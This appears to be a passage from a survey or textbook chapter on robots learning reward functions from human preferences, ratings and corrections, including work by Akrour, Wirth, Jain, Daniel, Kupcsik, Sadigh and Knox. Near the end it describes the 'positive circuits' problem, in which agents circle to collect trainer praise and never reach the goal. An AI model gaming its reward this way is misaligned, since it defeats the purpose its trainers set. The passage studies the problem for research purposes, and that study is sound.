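In the trials, the e-puck, a small wheeled robot, had to drive up to a stationary robot with its lights on, as a step towards robots that dock with each other. Akrour and colleagues divided what its camera could see into 16 states: five distances in each of three directions, and one state for "nothing in sight". The e-puck could stay still, drive forward or backward, or turn left or right.

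After each 80-step demonstration, the expert put the robot back at the start and triggered its front sensors if the run was better than the best so far, or its rear sensors if it was worse. In one version, the side sensors meant "neither better nor worse", which the program recorded as two contradictory preferences, one in each direction. This pair of preferences favours functions that score the two runs equally. With M = 1, such a function gives the pair a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, while a function that scores the runs 0.5 apart gives it 0.92 × 0.08, or about 0.07.

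The robot reached its target in all five trials after about five answers. The researchers served as the experts, and in one trial the expert mistakenly preferred a run that had spent much less time at the target. The weight on "nothing in sight" then rose above all the others and the robot's policy got worse, but the method recovered after one more answer.

Five answers were enough because the researchers had given the robot a table of the probabilities that each action would lead from one state to another. Assigning one of five actions to each of 16 states allows about 150 billion policies, but the robot could use the table to calculate a good one for any utility function. The answers only had to show which states were worth reaching. The trials are evidence that the method can work despite a human mistake, but they include only one such mistake, made by someone who knew how the algorithm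 worked.

A simulated grid world with 25 squares was harder. In an early version of the experiment, the program had learned to reach the goal in only 75% of runs after 60 answers. One reason was that it approximated its probabilities with a fixed sample of utility functions, most of which soon became too improbable to be useful. Another may have been that the simulated expert preferred whichever attempt reached the goal sooner and gave no credit for staying there. Akrour and colleagues concluded that an expert has to distinguish good behaviour from very good behaviour, as well as bad from very bad.

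### How much should the learner trust the expert?

In *Programming by Feedback*, Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues (2014) used a later version of the grid world, in which they varied the expert's reliability and the learner's estimate of it separately. They also reported tests on three other tasks. The title refers to their wider aim of letting people program a computer just by choosing between the solutions it offers.

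A program simulated the user. M_E was the largest gap in utility that the user could misjudge, and M_A was the value the learner assumed for M_E. Both took the values 0.25, 0.5 and 1, but M_A was never smaller than M_E, so the learner's assumption was either correct or too pessimistic.

Learning speed depended most on the user's actual reliability. Learning was faster with a reliable user whose error level the learner overestimated (actual M_E = 0.25, assumed M_A = 1) than with a less reliable user whose error level it estimated correctly (0.5 for both). With M_E fixed at 0.25, the user made more mistakes when M_A was 1 than when it was 0.25, even though the same rule generated the mistakes.

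A learner that assumes the user makes many mistakes changes its probabilities only slightly after each answer, so it keeps demonstrating poor runs that are hard to rank, and the user gets more of them wrong. When the user is reliable, a learner that assumes few mistakes improves faster and shows runs that differ more clearly, so the user ranks them more accurately. Mistakes were most common at the start, when all the runs were bad. Akrour and colleagues also expected difficulties at the end of training, when all the runs are good and differ only slightly.

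They did not test a learner that trusts the user too much, but the formula suggests that such a learner could permanently rule out the true utility function. Suppose the user has M_E = 1, the learner has M_A = 0.25, and the true utilities of two runs differ by 0.4. If the user errs as the averaged formula predicts, the answer is wrong about 12% of the time. The learner's model gives a mistake on such a large gap zero probability, so one wrong answer reduces the probability of the true utility function to zero, and later correct answers can't raise it. Too much distrust only slows learning. The finding that trust helps therefore applies to users who are reliable enough to justify it, and an engineer who doesn't know how reliable people are should probably set M_A too high rather than too low.

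### From the grid world to a humanoid robot

The other tasks were the cart-pole, the bicycle and the Nao, a humanoid robot 58 centimetres tall.

| Task | Source of knowledge about the dynamics | Trials | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world, 25 states | 1,000 random moves | 21 | About 30 |
| Cart-pole | 33,000 recorded steps | 48 | 2 |
| Bicycle | Simulator | 21 | 15 |
| Nao, 13 states | 1,000 random moves | 5 | 10 |
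| Nao, 20 states | 1,000 random moves | 5 | 24 |

Akrour and colleagues blamed the slow progress in the grid world on their description of a run, which recorded the time spent in each square but not which squares were next to each other. For the cart-pole, the description was nine numbers showing how closely the pole's angle and speed matched nine reference situations. The user preferred the run that kept the pole up longest, and two answers were enough at every level of error tested. The learned utility function gave the most weight to the situation nearest to balance.

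Akrour and colleagues compared this with the roughly 15 queries that Wilson and colleagues needed on the cart-pole. The comparison favours the newer method because its user saw runs of up to 3,000 steps instead of short clips, and its learner had estimated the dynamics in advance and could calculate a policy for any utility function.

For the bicycle, the policy was a neural network with 210 weights that could choose any steering force and any shift of the rider's weight within a range. Learning took 15 answers, compared with about 20 for Wilson and colleagues, whose rider had only five actions. Again, it was usually obvious to the user which of two runs was better, because a bicycle either fell within 300 steps or stayed up for all 30,000. Less reliable users slowed learning, but only gradually.

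The Nao had to reach a target posture, such as a raised hand, with three possible actions and runs of ten steps. In the version with 13 states, the shortest route to the target took five actions. With 20 states it took all ten, so one wasted move would keep the robot from reaching the target. The paper does not state who judged the runs. It measures success by a "true utility", so the researchers had a numerical criterion that a program could have used to judge them. The experiment shows that the method can run on a physical humanoid, but unlike the e-puck trials, it is not clear evidence of learning from a person.

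### Asking again instead of modelling mistakes

A learner can also handle an expert's mistakes by repeating comparisons. Róbert Busa-Fekete and colleagues did this in 2013 and 2014 with preference-based racing, which ranks a pool of candidate policies by how often the expert prefers their runs. According to the survey by Wirth and colleagues, the program drops a candidate once a statistical bound shows it is very unlikely to be among the best. When the expert cannot rank two runs, each policy gets half a win.

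The method needs no distance measure, utility function or model of error. Suppose one policy's runs are better than another's 90% of the time, but the expert gets 30% of the comparisons wrong. The better policy still wins 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 66% of them, so it still ranks first, but by a smaller margin.

The method requires many comparisons. With a Hoeffding bound, the kind the method uses, estimating one pair's win rate to within 0.1 with 95% confidence takes about 185 comparisons. A race can stop early when one policy is clearly worse, but every new generation of candidates requires fresh comparisons.

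### Few answers without a model of the dynamics

The methods that needed only a handful of answers relied on a simulator, a table of transitions or thousands of recorded steps. Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann (2016), in *Model-Free Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, tried to do without any of these. Their learner starts with no knowledge of the dynamics and improves its policy and its utility function together, in rounds:

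1. It fits a utility function to all the answers so far.
2. It improves the policy using that function as a learned reward.
3. It carries out ten new runs with the improved policy.
4. It picks a promising run and asks the expert to compare it with the best so far.

The first round requires two answers and each later round one. Forty rounds therefore take 400 runs but only about 40 answers.

Wirth and colleagues tried two ways of fitting the utility function. The simpler one looks for weights between −1 and 1 that make preferred runs score higher. A preference satisfied with a gap of 0.5 adds 0.5 to the total, and one violated by 0.5 subtracts 1, so violations count double. The other method is Bayesian, and its choice model almost always favors satisfying one more preference over widening the gaps on those already satisfied. With 20 answers, it gives a violated preference a probability of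 at most 0.025, but never zero, so a mistaken answer doesn't rule out the correct weights.

The policy update has to work for continuous actions, such as any force within a range, and must not settle on one behaviour too early, because nearly identical runs would make for uninformative queries. The program first estimates action values Q(s, a) from all the steps it has recorded. It then reweights the actions it has tried:

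new probability ∝ old probability × exp((Q(s, a) − V(s)) / η)

where V(s) is a baseline for the state and η controls how sharply the policy changes. Suppose that two actions each have a probability of 0.5, one with a value 1 above the baseline and the other 1 below. With η = 2, the new probabilities are 0.73 and 0.27. With η = 0.5, they are 0.98 and 0.02, and the policy almost stops trying the second action. The program sets η so that the difference between the old and new policies, measured by a standard quantity called the Kullback-Leibler divergence, stays below a fixed limit. It then fits a smooth policy to the reweighted actions so that it can also act in states it has not visited.

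On the grid world from *Programming by Feedback*, this method earned more reward for the same number of answers. On the acrobot, the median policy needed about 211 steps after 15 rounds, compared with 385 for an earlier method by Wirth and Fürnkranz that learned from action preferences. It also learned to balance the bicycle within 25 rounds and made good progress on swinging up a pendulum within 40. The simple way of fitting the utility function took less than 0.1 seconds per round and did about as well overall as the Bayesian one, which took 80 to 150 seconds. The learner did not choose runs for their information value, and Wirth and colleagues concluded that elaborate exploration may be unnecessary if the policy stays random enough to produce varied runs.

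These counts exclude the answers used when Wirth and colleagues adjusted several settings by hand on the same tasks, which also required further training runs. On the acrobot, a random policy rarely reaches the goal, so most pairs of runs tie. They made sure that each trial on this task produced a usable preference within the first three rounds.

The simulated expert computed its answers from the true reward or, on the acrobot, from the number of steps, and made no mistakes. Wirth and colleagues left noisy answers to future work, although their Bayesian method could in principle handle them. In 2016 it was unknown how a learner of this type would perform with an unreliable expert. Later researchers tested preference learners against simulated teachers with several kinds of faults.

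## Human judgements on robot arms and in simulated driving, 2013 to 2017

Most of the preference learners described so far got their answers from programs. In the same years, four research groups had people correct, rate or compare the behavior of robot arms and simulated cars. The tasks included moving a knife past a bystander and handing someone a bottle, and nobody had a ready-made reward for them that a program could use to give the answers.

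### Corrections at the checkout

In *Learning Trajectory Preferences for Manipulators via Iterative Improvement*, Jain, Wojcik and colleagues (2013) had people teach Baxter, a two-armed robot built for assembly lines, to move groceries across a checkout counter. An ordinary motion planner finds a path without collisions, but people also want the robot to keep a knife well away from anyone nearby, hold a vase upright, and move a heavy item around the eggs instead of over them.

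The robot scores each motion with a weighted sum of features, w · φ. In every round it samples a set of possible motions, ranks them by score and proposes the best. The person can accept the proposal or improve it in one of two ways. In a simulator on a desktop computer, they can go down the ranked list and click the first motion that is better than the top one. They can also take hold of the real arm, which supports its own weight and so moves easily, and shift a point on its path. The program then updates the weights:

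w ← w + φ(improved motion) − φ(proposed motion)

Suppose there are only two features, the knife's smallest distance from a person in metres and its tilt, and both weights start at 0. The robot proposes a motion with features (0.2, 0.5), and the person changes it to (0.6, 0.5). The weights become (0.4, 0). The person's version now scores 0.24, but a motion that keeps the knife 0.9 metres away scores 0.36, so if the planner finds that motion, the robot will propose something better than what the person showed it.

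This is why an improvement does not have to be optimal. Jain and colleagues only require that, on average,

s*(improved) ≥ s*(proposed) + α (s*(best) − s*(proposed)) − ξ

where s* is the person's true score, α is a fraction between 0 and 1, and ξ is the amount by which a correction falls short. If the proposal scores 2, the best possible motion scores 10 and α is 0.25, corrections must reach an average of 4. After T rounds, the average gap between the robot's proposals and the best motions is at most proportional to

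1 / (α√T) + (sum of all ξ) / (αT)

When no correction falls short, only the first term remains, and it halves when the number of rounds quadruples, whatever the value of α. Someone who always supplied the best motion would have an α of 1. With an α of 0.25, the limit is four times as high and takes 16 times as many rounds to fall to the same level. Small improvements therefore lead to the same result, though possibly much later. If people keep making corrections that mislead the robot, the second term may not shrink to zero. The proof also assumes that the person's true score is a weighted sum of the features the robot uses.

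To measure progress, an expert rated 1,300 motions from 16 checkout tasks on a scale from 1 to 5. The program was not trained on these ratings. The table shows scores on a standard measure of ranking quality, averaged over 20 rounds of feedback. A score of 1 means that the three top-ranked motions are those the expert would have chosen.

| Method | Tasks with a person nearby | All tasks |
|---|---|---|
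| Collision avoidance only | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| Hand-written preferences | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| Learning, with each correction treated as optimal | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| Learning, with each correction treated as an improvement | 0.80 | 0.83 |

The hand-written rules helped with vases and egg cartons but hardly at all when the robot carried something sharp near a person. The learner that treated each correction as the best possible motion did poorly because successive corrections contradicted each other. If the person moves the knife to 0.6 metres in one round and to 0.8 in the next, the two distances cannot both be the best, although each can be an improvement.

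Five people with no connection to the project then trained the real robot on ten tasks until they were satisfied. On average, a task took three clicks in the ranked list, two adjustments of the arm and 5.5 minutes. On harder tasks, people relied more on moving the arm, which is closer to demonstrating than to judging, although they only had to correct one point at a time.

The participants graded the motions from 1 to 5, giving an average of 3.8 to those they had taught and 3.6 to those taught by others. Jain and colleagues report an average difference of 0.6 between the two grades and conclude that preferences varied slightly between users. But that figure ignores which grade was higher, and two of the five participants graded the others' robots above their own. With so few people, the study is better evidence that untrained users can improve a robot's motions in minutes than that each user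 needs a personal score. Jain, Sharma and colleagues (2016) later extended the method to a second robot, the PR2, and a third way of giving corrections in *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback*.

### Ratings and a model that knows when it is guessing

A comparison between two runs conveys at most one bit of information. To get more from each answer, Daniel, Viering and colleagues (2014), in *Active Reward Learning*, asked for numerical ratings. They cite a 1956 review in which the psychologist George Miller concluded that people can convey between 1.6 and 3.9 bits when judging a single quality, enough to tell apart about 3 to 15 levels. Ratings can also show that one run is far better than another. However, people rate inconsistently, so the program has to treat each rating as an imprecise measurement.

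For this, Daniel and colleagues used a Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts an unknown value and also estimates how uncertain the prediction is. It assumes that similar outcomes deserve similar ratings. The outcome o is a short list of features describing a run, and the assumed similarity between two outcomes is

k(o, o′) = θ₀² exp(−‖o − o′‖² / 2θ₁²)

where θ₀ sets how widely the ratings vary and θ₁ how quickly the similarity fades with distance. The program estimates both from the data, along with β, the variance of the expert's errors.

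The calculation is simple when the expert has rated only one outcome. Let θ₀ and θ₁ be 1, β be 0.1 and the rating be 0.8, on a scale where 0 is the program's prediction before it has any ratings. For a new outcome with similarity k to the rated one, the predicted rating is 0.8k / 1.1 and the variance is 1 − k² / 1.1.

| Distance from the rated outcome | Predicted rating | Standard deviation σ | σ / √β |
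|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.99 | 3.1 |

Even at distance 0, the prediction stays a little below 0.8, because the expert may have been too generous. Further away, the prediction returns to 0 and the uncertainty rises almost to its level before the rating.

The program uses the last column to decide when to ask the expert for a rating. After each round of practice, it finds the run most likely to beat the best one rated so far. If the expert hasn't already rated that run, the program divides the uncertainty in its predicted rating by the size of the expert's usual errors, and asks only if the ratio is above a threshold λ. With λ = 3, it would ask about the outcome in the bottom row of the table and rely on its own predictions for the other two. When the program asks, the robot repeats the run in front of the expert, who rates it. The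 policy learns from the predicted ratings of all the runs.

### Picking up a box without seeing it

In the main test, a robot arm with a five-fingered hand had to pick up a cardboard box with metal bars inside, weighing 350 grams in all. The robot had no camera and no information about the box. The policy set the positions of 15 finger joints, and the features were the forces at the fingertips. In each of three trials, the robot made 150 attempts and the expert rated grasps between −1,000 and 1,000.

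The robot learned to lift the box and keep it upright in all three trials. It needed 6 ratings in the first and 12 in the second. In the third, a joint in the thumb broke after about 80 attempts. The old grasp stopped working, and the hand began to produce forces unlike any the expert had rated. Nobody had programmed the robot to detect a broken thumb, but uncertainty rose, and the threshold rule triggered requests for more ratings. The robot found another grasp after 27 ratings in total.

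Daniel and colleagues also trained the robot with a hand-coded reward that used the same features and aimed for a certain total force across the fingers. By the end of training, the robot picked up the box reliably in two trials and in 10 of 15 attempts in the third, but it did not keep the box in its original orientation. The learned reward did better because the expert saw the orientation and lowered the rating when it was wrong, so the program could learn which patterns of force went with a good grasp. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the engineer, who could have used a camera to reward orientation directly. The hand-coded reward, which Daniel and colleagues themselves call naive, contained nothing about orientation, which is difficult to express in fingertip forces.

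The robot also learned to grasp a wooden pestle using only the six ratings from the first trial with the box, though the pestle was similar in size to the box and there was only one such trial.

Daniel, Kroemer and colleagues (2015), in *Active Reward Learning with a Novel Acquisition Function*, state that they themselves were the human experts in the robot experiments. Six ratings is therefore the number needed from someone who knew the features and how the program used the ratings. They left a study of non-expert users to future work.

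The same group made one of the few direct comparisons between a simulated expert and a person. In a simulated reaching task, a program rated each run by the arm's distance from a target and added random errors. A human expert then rated runs of the same task using a vertical bar on the screen, and learning progressed in much the same way. This supports using simulated experts for tasks with a visible target and a single criterion, but the result may not extend to grasping, where the expert had to weigh firmness against orientation.

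### Asking only when the answer would change the policy

The 2014 rule can request unnecessary ratings because it is designed to improve the reward model, even when a better one would no longer help the robot. On the reaching task, it kept requesting ratings after the policy had stopped improving. In their 2015 paper, Daniel and colleagues proposed a criterion called expected policy divergence. For each run it might ask about, the program calculates the policy it would learn if the rating were somewhat above its prediction, and the policy it would learn if the rating were somewhat below. It compares each with the policy it would learn without asking, and requests a rating only if the average difference exceeds a threshold.

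This resembles the reasoning behind APRIL, in which a model of the expert is useful only for finding a good policy. On a simulated pendulum swing-up task, the new criterion led to slightly better performance with less than half as many questions. A real robot then learned to swing up a one-metre pendulum in all three trials, with an average of about eight ratings. The criterion takes more computer time, but not more of the expert's time, because the program must repeat the policy update for every run it considers.

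### Handing over a bottle

*Learning Dynamic Robot-to-Human Object Handover from Human Feedback* (Kupcsik, Hsu and Lee, 2016) used feedback from the person taking part in the task, rather than from someone watching from the side as in the experiments above. A robot arm handed a 1.5-litre water bottle to a person walking up to it, who took the bottle, judged the handover and walked away. A receiver can feel whether the robot pulls back or lets go too late, which an onlooker could easily miss.

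The receiver could rate a handover from 1 to 10 or say that it was better or worse than another. Kupcsik and colleagues fitted one Gaussian process to both kinds of answer. For comparisons, they used the same kind of choice model as Wilson and colleagues, but based it on the difference in reward between two handovers instead of the difference in distance from a target. The model treats a rating as the true reward plus a random error. The program looks for rewards that make all the answers probable while giving similar rewards to similar handovers. It then predicts rewards for many handovers that never took place and uses these predictions to improve the policy.

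The receivers gave ratings mostly to very good and very bad handovers. Kupcsik and colleagues had expected this, because people can say with confidence that a handover feels human or that the robot failed to let go. This suggests that comparisons are most useful for handovers between those extremes. Wirth and colleagues thought the experiments suggested that mixing the two kinds of feedback improves performance, though they wanted more tests with people. The five handover trials cannot show whether it does, because receivers could use both kinds throughout.

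The policy chose seven settings of a controller the researchers had designed: four for the stiffness of the arm, one for how readily the fingers opened, and two for the distances at which the robot started and stopped tracking the person's hand by camera. The best settings depend on how fast the hand is moving, so the policy's average settings were a + As, where s is the hand's speed and a and A are lists the program learned. Each trial had 40 handovers before the first change to the policy and 10 before each later change.

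Over the five trials, the average reward rose from 6.8 to about 8. The same fitted model that trained the policy also produced these values, so an error in the model could have inflated them. The changes in the robot's behaviour are more convincing because they make physical sense. The arm became about half as stiff against rotation, which let the bottle turn with the person's hand. For a hand moving at 1 metre per second, the policy also reduced stiffness in the direction that carries the bottle's weight, from 474 to 193 newtons per metre, so the person felt less force. Receivers liked handovers to a stationary hand that lasted 0.4 to 0.6 seconds, similar to handovers between people, and disliked ones in which the robot held on for a second or two.

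Kupcsik and colleagues acknowledge that they tested one object with a small number of people. They avoided using demonstrations because they considered them difficult to collect for this task, but *Learning-based Dynamic Robot-to-Human Handover* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) later combined preference learning with 1,000 recorded demonstrations of handovers between people. In its user studies, handovers were faster and more comfortable when the robot adapted to a moving receiver than when it assumed the receiver was standing still.

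### Designing two drives to compare

Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) worked with simulated driving in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*. They note that people have trouble demonstrating some behaviours, such as an aggressive driving manoeuvre, or rating them with a number. In their system, a person therefore watches two short drives and says only which is better. The system scores each drive with a weighted sum of features, which might include the car's speed and its distance from other cars, and estimates the person's weights from these answers.

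In Daniel's work, people could judge only runs the robot had already carried out, because the outcome of a set of finger positions was not known in advance. Sadigh and colleagues had a model of how the car moves, so their program could design pairs of physically possible drives for people to compare.

The program gives every possible list of weights a probability and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule after each answer. The volume that an answer removes is the amount by which their total falls below 1 before the program scales it back up. Since it cannot know the answer beforehand, it looks for a pair that removes a lot of volume either way:

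choose A and B to maximise min( E[1 − P(A preferred | w)], E[1 − P(B preferred | w)] )

where E is the average over the current probabilities of w. If nearly all the lists predict that the person will prefer A, the expected answer removes almost nothing, so the pair gets a low value.

Sadigh and colleagues proved a limit on the number of rounds the method needs. In the driving simulator, it approached the desired reward faster than methods that picked their questions passively or did not design them. They then tested it in a user study.

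### Two identical drives

Erdem Bıyık and colleagues found a flaw in this objective, which they set out to correct in *Asking Easy Questions* (2019). By then, volume removal had become a popular way of choosing questions. The flaw is that the objective can favour pairs of drives that are almost the same. A small calculation shows why. Suppose that there are four equally probable lists of weights, and that a choice model like Bradley-Terry gives these probabilities that the person prefers drive A:

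| Pair of drives | Lists 1 and 2 | Lists 3 and 4 | Smallest volume removed | Information gain in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All lists favour A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| The lists disagree | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.53 |
| A and B are identical | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

If the two drives are identical, the person can only guess, so either answer halves the probability of every list. The program counts this as a removed volume of 0.5, which is the highest score any pair can get on this objective, because the volumes removed by the two answers always add up to 1. But scaling then returns every list to its previous probability, so the program learns nothing from the answer.

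The remedy is to maximise information gain, the expected reduction in the learner's uncertainty about the weights:

information gain = H(answer) − E[H(answer | w)]

H is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty that equals 1 bit for a fair coin and 0.47 bits for a 90% chance. The gain is highest when the learner cannot predict the answer, which makes the first term large, and a person with any particular weights would find the answer obvious, which makes the second term small. For the pair on which the lists disagree, the gain is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits, and for identical drives it is 1 − 1 = 0. Wilson and colleagues' expected belief change, from 2012, would also have given identical clips a value of zero, because it measures the probabilities after scaling.

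The flaw doesn't overturn the 2017 results, because a program that designs drives by gradual adjustment may stop at a useful pair without reaching a useless one. But a more thorough search could have produced worse questions.

Other follow-up work tried to make the approach more efficient. *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning* (2018) says it is quite inefficient to design each question from a continuous range of drives, and selects questions in batches. In *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019) objected that one-bit answers are a very slow way to learn a function with many dimensions. They had people give demonstrations first, even imperfect ones, and used comparisons to refine the result.

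### What the engineers still had to supply

None of the four systems needed a finished reward function, but each relied on other expert knowledge.

| Task | What the learned function could take into account | Where the motions came from | Model of the surroundings or dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkout | 75 features of the motion, plus distances between labelled objects | A motion planner | Full knowledge of the objects and their positions |
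| Grasping | Fingertip forces | Random variation of 15 joint positions | None |
| Handover | Seven controller settings and the speed of the hand | A controller designed for the task | None for learning |
| Driving | A chosen set of driving features | Optimisation of each pair of drives | A model of how the car moves |

The checkout robot required the most preparation because someone had to label objects as heavy, fragile, sharp and so on. The program learned separate weights for each combination of labels. Six labels gave 36 combinations with four features each, which made 144 weights in addition to the 75 for the motion itself. The labels let the robot apply what people taught it about one fragile object to others. A robot trained on similar tasks performed better at the start of a new one, although the advantage was smaller when both the object and the surroundings had changed.

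Daniel and colleagues point out that the checkout method would not work directly for grasping, because it requires a model that predicts what a motion will do before the robot proposes it. Their own robot needed no such model, but it had to learn by practice instead, carrying out 150 real grasps per trial.

The number of settings to learn mattered as well. In the simulated reaching task, Daniel and colleagues used movement primitives, which are formulas that turn a list of adjustable numbers into a smooth motion. Their policy had 100 of these numbers, 20 for each of five joints. Kupcsik and colleagues did not use movement primitives for the handover because their own controller had only seven settings. They also chose starting values that gave the robot a firm enough grip not to drop the bottle. Their robot's first handovers therefore scored 6.8 out of 10, and human feedback refined a skill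 that engineers had largely built.

The features also limit what people can teach. The checkout and driving systems could represent only preferences that were weighted sums of features. Biyik, Huynh and colleagues later removed this restriction in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* by fitting a Gaussian process to comparisons, which lets the reward rise and then fall as a feature increases. Even a more flexible function can't make up for a missing feature. If two grasps produced the same fingertip forces but only one kept the box upright, Daniel's robot would have predicted the same rating for both, however often the expert rated the tilted one lower.

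## What people mean by reward and punishment, 2012 to 2017

Suppose a robot turns towards a ball and its trainer presses the positive key. The designer of the learning program has to decide what that signal means. It could be a reward, one point towards a total that the robot should maximize. It could be a label, meaning that turning is the right action in that position. Or it could be a comment on progress, meaning that turning is better than what the robot usually does there.

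Whether the signal is a reward, a label or a comment on progress matters once the robot turns every time. If it is a reward, the trainer should keep pressing the key. If it is a label, the trainer can stop because the label stays valid, and if it is a comment on progress, the trainer should stop because there is no further progress to praise. Pilarski's prosthetic arm added the signals up as rewards, while TAMER treated them as ratings of single actions, which is closer to labelling. From 2012, researchers tested which assumption fits the feedback people actually give.

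### Mostly praise

People who train agents tend to praise more than they punish. In Thomaz and Breazeal's virtual kitchen, 16 of 18 trainers gave more positive than negative signals during the first quarter of training, when the agent was usually at its worst. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, found the same pattern in the records of 46 people who had trained TAMER agents on Tetris or the mountain car. Forty-five gave more praise than punishment in total, and the other gave equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris agents could not clear ten lines per game, but their trainers praised them more than they punished them.

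An extra point on every rating does no harm if the agent only compares the ratings of different actions in one state, because their order stays the same. It can do a lot of harm if the agent adds up the ratings over time. For example, if a trainer gives +1, +1, +1 and −1 for the four steps of a loop, each lap earns 2 points. Reaching the goal ends the run, so an agent that does not discount later rewards can earn more by repeating the loop, however large the bonus for reaching the goal.

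Knox and Stone named this the positive circuits problem in a 2012 paper, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*. The height bonus similarly kept the mountain car rocking below the top, but here the trainer punished the agent on every lap and still made circling worthwhile.

Discounting weakens the effect. The table compares circling forever with walking to a goal five steps away, assuming the trainer gives +1 for each of those five steps.

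| Discount factor γ | Return from circling | Return from going to the goal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| 0.9 | 5.8 | 4.1 |
| 0.99 | 50.8 | 4.9 |
| 1 | No limit | 5 |

With γ = 0, as in TAMER, the agent chooses actions based only on the predicted next signal. At the fourth step, continuing the loop has a predicted rating of −1, so the agent leaves if another action has a higher one.

Designers seem to have worked around the problem before anyone described it. With hand-written rewards, the discount factor γ is rarely below 0.9, but Knox and Stone found that most earlier projects with human rewards had used values between 0.7 and 0.9. Pilarski's arm used 0.99, but its time steps were so short that it also discounted rewards steeply over time.

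### Agents that preferred praise to the goal

To test the idea on the mountain car, Knox and Stone used feedback models from 19 earlier trainers as reward functions. An agent learned from each model for 4,000 runs, at 15 discount factors from 0 to 1. Without discounting, all 19 models produced a car that never reached the goal within the 400-step limit. At a discount factor of 0.99, 18 of them did. The cars that failed generally collected more predicted praise than the ones that succeeded. However, these trainers had taught agents that considered only the next signal, and they might have given different feedback to an agent that looked further ahead.

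Knox and Stone therefore recruited people online to train such agents directly. A simulated robot had to find water in a grid of 30 squares, by a route of at least 19 moves. The program, VI-TAMER, modelled the trainer's feedback as TAMER does and then updated the value of every square:

V(s) ← the highest value of Ĥ(s, a) + γV(s′) over all actions a

where s′ is the square to which action a leads. It repeated this for the whole grid about 40 times per move, so the robot nearly always took the best action according to the feedback so far. If it failed to reach the water, slow learning was unlikely to be the cause.

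Success became rarer as the discount factor rose. Knox and Stone found at least one loop with a positive total in the feedback of 35 of the 42 trainers, including half of those who punished more than they praised. At high discount factors, the robots whose trainers had been most negative were the most successful. One trainer, whose robot used a discount factor of 0.9, reported that only the punishment key worked.

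### A task that never ends

Circling gives a higher return because reaching the goal ends the praise. Knox and Stone removed this penalty by sending the agent from the goal straight back to the start and continuing to add up its reward, which turns a series of separate runs (an episodic task) into a continuing one. In the example above, the agent now earns 1 point per step indefinitely by repeating the five praised steps to the goal, and 0.5 points per step by circling. With γ = 0.99, the returns are 100 and about 51, so the agent goes to the goal. Adding a point to every step would raise both returns equally, so the agent would still choose the goal.

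Each discount factor had 20 to 23 trainers. Success was about equally common at all values from 0 to 0.99 and less common only at 1, which designers normally avoid for continuing tasks. Knox and Stone described this as the first successful use of human reward with a long horizon. They had reported it in 2013 in *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward*.

The robots that looked ahead also learned more about the task. Of the 19 that trained successfully with γ = 0.99, 18 could reach the water from each of ten squares off the usual route. When Knox and Stone blocked that route, 9 of the 19 found another. Only one robot with γ = 0.9 and one with γ = 1 found another route, and none with a lower γ did. A short-sighted agent learns what to do on each square without learning where it is going. Knox, Stone and Breazeal (2013) acknowledge in *Teaching Agents with Human Feedback* that its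 trainer has to micromanage it.

The success depended on a small world with known rules, in which the program could update the value of every square many times per move. In larger tasks, a program has to concentrate on states close to the current one. When Knox and Stone gave the grid-world robot a planner that worked this way, the median number of moves before it first found the water rose from 70 to 250. They suspected praise was again part of the cause. Values start at 0 and the feedback, which is mostly positive, raises them, so the squares the robot has already visited end up with higher values than the unfamiliar ones on the way to the goal.

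In another version of the task, the grid also contained a pit that ended the run. When the task was divided into separate runs, more robots succeeded with the weaker planner than with the thorough one, possibly because the weaker planner was less likely to find a loop that added reward without completing the task. Knox and Stone recommended short-sighted learning for practical applications and left longer horizons to further research.

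### Five behaviours for Nexi

*Training a Robot via Human Feedback* (Knox, Stone and Breazeal, 2013) describes TAMER's first test on a physical robot, which used the short-sighted approach. Nexi was a wheeled robot that could turn left, turn right, move forward or stay still. The trainer moved an object around the room and pressed buttons on a presentation remote to give feedback of +1 or −1. Infrared cameras tracked the object and the robot, and the program used only the distance and angle between them.

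The program predicted the feedback for an action by averaging past ratings of that action in the most similar situations. The number it averaged was the square root of the number available, rounded down, so with 30 ratings of left turns it averaged 5. It also moved ratings from less similar situations towards 0, so that a few early punishments would not make the robot avoid an action altogether.

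| Behaviour | What Nexi had to do | Minutes of active training | Minutes in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to | Face the object, drive up to it and stop | 27.3 | 38.5 |
| Keep conversational distance | Approach and stop about two feet away | 9.5 | 11.4 |
| Look away | Turn until the object is behind it | 5.9 | 7.9 |
| Toy tantrum | Stay still if the object is close in front, otherwise turn from side to side | 4.7 | 6.9 |
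| Magnetic control | Move as if the object repels it from behind | 7.3 | 16.4 |

Nexi eventually learned all five behaviours, but some training sessions failed. The most common cause was that the object left the cameras' range. The program then kept using the last known position, while the trainer judged the robot by where the object really was. A trainer who had moved the object to the robot's left might praise a left turn, and the program would record this as praise for turning left when the object was on the right. The other main cause was a delay between choosing a new action and visibly carrying it out, which could lead the program to credit feedback to the wrong action.

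Knox and colleagues added an alarm that sounded when the cameras lost the object, and made each action last 1.5 or 2.5 seconds. With the alarm in place, the trainer successfully taught the remaining four behaviours in four consecutive sessions. "Go to" took the longest to teach, but it wasn't necessarily the hardest, because the trainer taught it before the alarm was added and before gaining practice and finding a better strategy.

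The only trainer was Knox, who had helped invent the method. The study shows that a trainer can teach a robot quite different behaviours by changing only the feedback and the object's movements. It is weaker evidence about people who don't know how the program interprets their signals.

### Counting signals as evidence

Griffith and colleagues proposed policy shaping in 2013, which treats each signal as evidence about whether an action is right. Let C be the probability that a signal is correct, and let Δ be the number of positive signals minus the number of negative ones for an action in a given state. Then

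P(action is right) = C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

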